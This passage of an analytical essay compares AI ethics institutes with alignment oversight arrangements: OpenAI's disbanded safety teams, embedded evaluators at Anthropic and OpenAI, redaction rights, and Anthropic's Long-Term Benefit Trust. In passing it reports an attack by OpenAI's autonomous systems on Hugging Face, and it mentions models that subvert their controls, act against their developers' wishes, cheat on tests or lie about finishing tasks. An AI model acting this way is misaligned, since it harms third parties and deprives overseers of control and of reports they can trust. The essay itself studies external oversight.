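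Both theories can explain almost any outcome once it is known. For example, they can explain an institute's agreement with its funder by its dependence, and its rebellion by too little dependence. Testing them properly would require measuring each institute's dependence when it started, then making a prediction that could prove wrong.

### Whether the old institutes turned to safety

Since about 2022, governments and donors have focused much more on the risks of the most advanced AI models. Institutes seeking funding could have moved from fairness and privacy towards safety, but few of those in the table clearly did.

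The Cambridge centre now works on catastrophic risk, but AI safety was part of its plan from the start. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity reported that members of the centre were taking part in a European Union scientific panel. That summer the institute also reported on a project on AI for social good and an observatory on digital well-being.

The Partnership on AI also had a safety programme from its early years. Its *PAI Annual Report 2025* (2026) points to papers on documenting the effects of large general-purpose models and on the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Governance is more prominent in its work than it was, but a forum founded to write best practices would probably have taken up these subjects anyway once governments started to regulate them.

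The AI Now Institute instead turned to studying corporate power. In November 2026 it published a guest report on how AI companies are structured and whether those structures hold them to their stated missions. The institute says its staff also discussed what the midterm elections meant for data centres. It does work on safety, but mostly in the older engineering sense of whether a system is reliable enough for its intended use.

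The smaller institutes that survived changed their names more than their subjects. San Francisco put "AI" in its centre's name and kept its interest in bias and privacy. The Australian school still uses the 3A Institute's questions about autonomy and assurance. ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* lists Microsoft, Meta and the country's defence department among the school's donors since 2021. The school therefore has more reason than before to consider what companies and the military want, but the list does not show that these donors have influenced its teaching.

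The clearest turn to safety was at DeepMind, where the responsibility staff began testing whether models could help someone build weapons. By then the original ethics unit no longer existed.

Most new funding for AI safety went to new bodies. Britain, for example, set up what became the AI Security Institute instead of expanding its data ethics centre. One likely reason is that testing advanced models requires engineers and a lot of computing power, which few ethics institutes had. New bodies also let ministers and donors choose the leaders and the agenda.

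### Humanity AI

The largest recent funding pledge for the older concerns came in October 2025, when ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* sets out a five-year plan covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. Security here includes driverless cars and automated lending decisions. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors is the fiscal sponsor.

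The $500 million is more than eighteen times what donors promised the Harvard and MIT fund in 2017, but it is split between grants that each foundation makes in line with the shared priorities and grants from a smaller common fund. Some of the money might have gone to similar causes without the coalition.

In May 2026 the common fund announced its first awards, worth $8 million. The Ford Foundation names ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including AI Now, the Partnership on AI (2026) and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. The other $3 million is for a project on giving communities a say in AI. The research institute Data & Society leads the project, which will begin with meetings in public libraries. The announcement gives a total of twelve grantees, and the twelfth may be the Digital Public Library of America, a partner in the project.

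The MacArthur Foundation separately announced $10 million in grants to eight organisations. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each received $2 million. Brookings and the LSE are far older than the field of AI ethics.

Of the $18 million in these two rounds, $3 million went to bodies in the table ($2.5 million to AI Now and $500,000 to the Partnership). The other $15 million went to newsrooms, think tanks, campaign groups and a few newer research institutes. So even funding for work on AI's social effects has mostly gone to organisations other than the institutes founded between 2016 and 2019. However, the coalition funds only some kinds of work, and several of those institutes are outside the United States.

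Humanity AI also seems more open to groups it doesn't already know than the Harvard and MIT fund was. In September it invited applications for another $10 million, more than it had given to the groups it chose itself. The older fund gave only a very small part of its money through an open call. Humanity AI (2026) limited its call to American non-profits with community-led projects in education, work or culture, and encouraged applicants who had never seen themselves as having a role in AI. Applications closed on 21 October.

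The coalition could make funding less varied than it looks for institutes that already rely on these foundations. AI Now's known grants between November 2025 and May 2026 came from Ford, MacArthur and Humanity AI, the coalition of which Ford and MacArthur are founding members. If the coalition's members lose interest together, or stop giving when its five years end in 2030, AI Now could lose all three funders at about the same time.

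## What the record suggests for AI alignment organisations

Many alignment organisations work inside AI companies or need something that only those companies can give them, so they may run into the same trouble as the ethics institutes. The institutes' histories suggest five questions to ask about any such body:

- **Who can dissolve it?** Google needed nine days to set up and cancel its outside council. The Governance of AI Program outlasted the rest of its Oxford institute because it had left the university.
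- **Who pays, and for how long?** Cambridge's ten-year grant gave its centre time to find other money.
- **Who can delay or cut its reports?** Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper, while Axon's board published its advice against face recognition.
- **What can it see?** Axon's board knew about the Taser drone a year before the public did, and lost that view when its members resigned.
- **What happens to its work if it closes?** Nobody was left to update Buckingham's framework for schools, but other officials took over the British data ethics centre's form for recording algorithms.

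These questions come from individual cases, since seventeen organisations were too few for statistics to show much. Freedom to publish, for example, seemed to do little to help an institute survive. It matters more for alignment organisations, because outsiders learn nothing from an assessor that can't publish its findings.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

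OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's total had quadrupled, the same amount would have been 5 per cent of it.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never come close to 20 per cent, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that it was never clear how OpenAI would calculate the share. OpenAI has not published a figure. When it closed the team, it still had more than three years to keep its promise to them.

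Two later OpenAI teams also ended. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. It closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company, partly to publish more freely. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of benefiting humanity, and disbanded it in February 2026. Platformer reported that the team's six or seven members moved to other teams. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

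These endings look much like the reorganisations at Google and Microsoft. The teams' names are gone and their staff have scattered, but some of their work continues because OpenAI still does alignment research. Superalignment's best-known paper, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, came out five months before the team closed, and anyone can still use it.

A promise of resources is easier to enforce if it gives an amount for each year and somebody outside the management chain checks that it is kept. As far as the public knows, OpenAI's promise had neither. The team's leaders could complain to the managers who were refusing them chips, or resign.

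### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. His pledge came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

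Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, had started work with this access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest. A dash means the detail does not seem to be public.

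| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's power over reports | No veto; redactions in preset categories | Redactions of confidential information; conditions on using what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
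| Payment | – | – | None, though OpenAI supplies computing and workspace |

The METR terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within one of the preset categories. A company could therefore stretch a category, although METR could complain in public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), says OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,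 Apollo can report the refusal.

This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and half-remembered claims. It also means that an employee who tells an assessor about a problem can't be sure the public will hear of it. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to raise a concern in confidence would probably go elsewhere.

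Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's limits in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. This restriction is serious because a company may use its most capable systems for months before selling them.

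Goodfire is a different sort of assessor because it studies what happens inside a model as it computes, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that OpenAI might one day buy has a possible conflict of interest, although the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour.

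In its pilot with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope. It examines the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including any bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

OpenAI's principles also include a period for fixing what assessors find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give software companies time to fix flaws, since publishing an unfixed one can help attackers. A delay is harder to defend when the finding is about the company's judgement and there is nothing to patch.

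Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Altman pledged "employee-like" access, but Transluce says OpenAI has not given it that.

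### What METR could and could not publish

METR's recent work at Anthropic allows a rare comparison of two assessments by the same evaluator at the same company. Both dealt with dangers that Anthropic had discussed in its August 2026 risk report.

| | Misalignment review, October 2026 | AI research assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews and internal data |
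| Anthropic's formal rights | Veto publication and redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic cut | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that models act against their developers' wishes. The reviewers had access to only one document, so Anthropic had little to remove. They also had little formal independence, since Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether, but in practice they changed none of their conclusions.

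For the November assessment, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took eleven weeks, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its staffing as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

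METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR published this conclusion freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

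More access therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgement but left readers less able to check it. They could compare the October review's reasoning with the risk report's, but they have to trust METR on the most important points in the November assessment. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic's reason is respectable. Details of how to accelerate AI research would be valuable to competitors, and people worried about the pace of AI have their own reasons not to spread them. The counterargument is that safety assessment is too immature to rely on private judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can keep a client's books private because everyone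 knows the rules for checking them, but if AI assessors keep their evidence private, other researchers can't work out what the rules for assessing AI should be.

METR's right to describe the redactions is a partial remedy. It listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Access also did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

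The November work began two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic had a wider right to redact than the preset categories in those terms allow. Later reports may therefore lose less to redaction. Once METR's six staff have published a full assessment, the amount of evidence made public will show whether they do.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to influence Anthropic through its board. Its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, and they choose a majority of the directors. That power is in principle much stronger than a right to publish reports, because a board can replace the chief executive.

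The majority was weaker in practice when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangements on the forum LessWrong in early October. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. It had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote if the board split evenly. The trustees could end this by filling the vacant seat.

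Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Under the proposed structure, the Trust keeps its board majority, while the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that this could shield long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also leaves a small group in charge.

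Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The trust agreement is not public, loops notes, so outsiders cannot read the exact conditions for amendment. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' share counts towards it, nobody could reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders could then block impatient investors from changing the Trust, but the Trust would be less secure against the founders themselves.

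Trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes, and without such a rule nobody could correct them. But a body meant to restrain a company is weaker if the people it restrains can help rewrite its powers, and the public cannot judge how much weaker without seeing the agreement. The Trust is still a considerable advance on the ethics boards at Google and Axon, which had no say over who ran the company.

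### How the arrangements score

The scores below are rough judgements on a scale from 0 (the company decides) to 2 (the body is well protected). The column for OpenAI's assessors is based mostly on Transluce's and Apollo's terms.

| | Superalignment | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | OpenAI: 0 | Anthropic can end the access but not METR: 1 | OpenAI can end the access but not the assessors: 1 | Amendable on unpublished terms: 1 |
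| Who pays, and for how long | OpenAI, with an unkept promise: 0 | No company payment for the autumn's work; future length unclear: 1 | Transluce unpaid; pilots of six weeks to four months: 1 | Not public: – |
| Who can delay or cut reports | OpenAI: 0 | Limited redactions, no veto: 1 | Redactions and requests for delay: 1 | No regular public reports: – |
| Access | Internal models, but too little computing: 1 | Employee-like: 2 | Narrow and approved in advance: 1 | Through the directors it elects: 1 |
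| What happens to its work | Papers remain; staff scattered: 1 | Reports remain; cut evidence stays at Anthropic: 1 | Public reports remain; a board committee gets Transluce's full version: 1 | Unclear: – |

A total score would be misleading because a high score for access does not make up for a zero on publication. The outside assessors do better than Superalignment mainly because they would still exist if a company ended their access. METR, for example, could continue assessing other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

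The short pilots are a weak point because an assessor that hopes for a longer second contract has a reason to be agreeable during the first, even if it is unpaid. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. If they agreed on the second assessment before Transluce published the first, Transluce could not lose the later work by publishing a critical report.

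Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. This preserves the evidence and gives it to people who can act on it. But the committee is part of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it is not fully independent of the company. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could hold a second copy.

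### Why alignment bodies may be safer than ethics institutes

The record of the ethics institutes may be too pessimistic a guide for alignment organisations, because companies need alignment research for their own purposes. COMPAS wrongly scored defendants, who were not its customers, so the vendor could keep selling it. But a model that cheats on its tests or lies about finishing a task is a bad product, and may harm the company that built it. Training models on human feedback, which helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT usable, grew partly out of alignment research. Cotra writes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Few ethics teams had that much effect on a company's main business.

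Alignment also attracts much more money. Britain's planned spending on its AI Security Institute, for example, is far more than the starting budget of its data ethics centre. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If even a small part of that went to research on AI risk, it could pay for many independent evaluators.

Laws are also starting to help. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic says companies also pledged, in an agreement with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Public bodies hardly used the British form on government algorithms until it became mandatory. If governments required outside assessments,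 companies would need assessors much as they now need accountants.

### Why they may be more exposed

Unlike most ethics researchers, evaluators of advanced AI depend on companies for access to what they study. ProPublica could investigate COMPAS without the vendor's cooperation because courts keep records of defendants, but nobody can examine an unreleased model without its developer's permission. This meets Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions for power over an organisation: the evaluator needs access, the company can freely withhold it, and nobody else can supply it. Working with several companies helps an evaluator survive, but access to Google's models cannot make up for missing evidence about Anthropic's.

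Companies will probably keep paying for alignment work that finds faults before customers do. They have less reason to pay for a public finding that they should delay a profitable model or stop a training run. Google's plan to move about 90 responsibility staff to the division that handles lobbying suggests that even people who test for weapons risks cannot count on staying close to the models.

Funding for AI alignment organisations may be less independent than its size suggests. Coefficient Giving has been a main funder of much of the field, including GovAI. If Anthropic's founders also become large donors, many evaluators could depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with the value of the company they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity, but a grant funded by selling that equity creates a weaker form of the same conflict of interest.

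Evaluators and AI company staff are also personally close. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, its authority depends on Anthropic's consent, and its staff have social ties to the companies. METR has disclosed such ties and says it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with similar friendships might have to step aside. But the field is so small that excluding everyone with friends at a leading laboratory would exclude many of the best evaluators, and METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that its staff can keep friendships from affecting their judgement. However, friendships are most likely to affect which questions an assessor never asks, and there is no record of those questions.

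Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power. METR tells the public more than bank examiners, who usually keep their findings confidential, but the examiners have legal powers. A bank cannot send them away, decide what they may see or ignore an order to fix what they find. METR's access depends on a company's promise, as the rights of Axon's board did.

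Alignment work as a whole therefore looks likely to outlast most of the ethics teams, because companies have a use for it. The independence of the people who check that work is much less secure, and more funding will not change this while companies control access. A law could protect their independence by giving assessors a right to enter and a fixed term, and by letting someone other than the company rule on redactions. British ministers promised laws for both the data ethics centre and the AI Security Institute, but neither had passed by late 2026, which suggests caution about waiting for one. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
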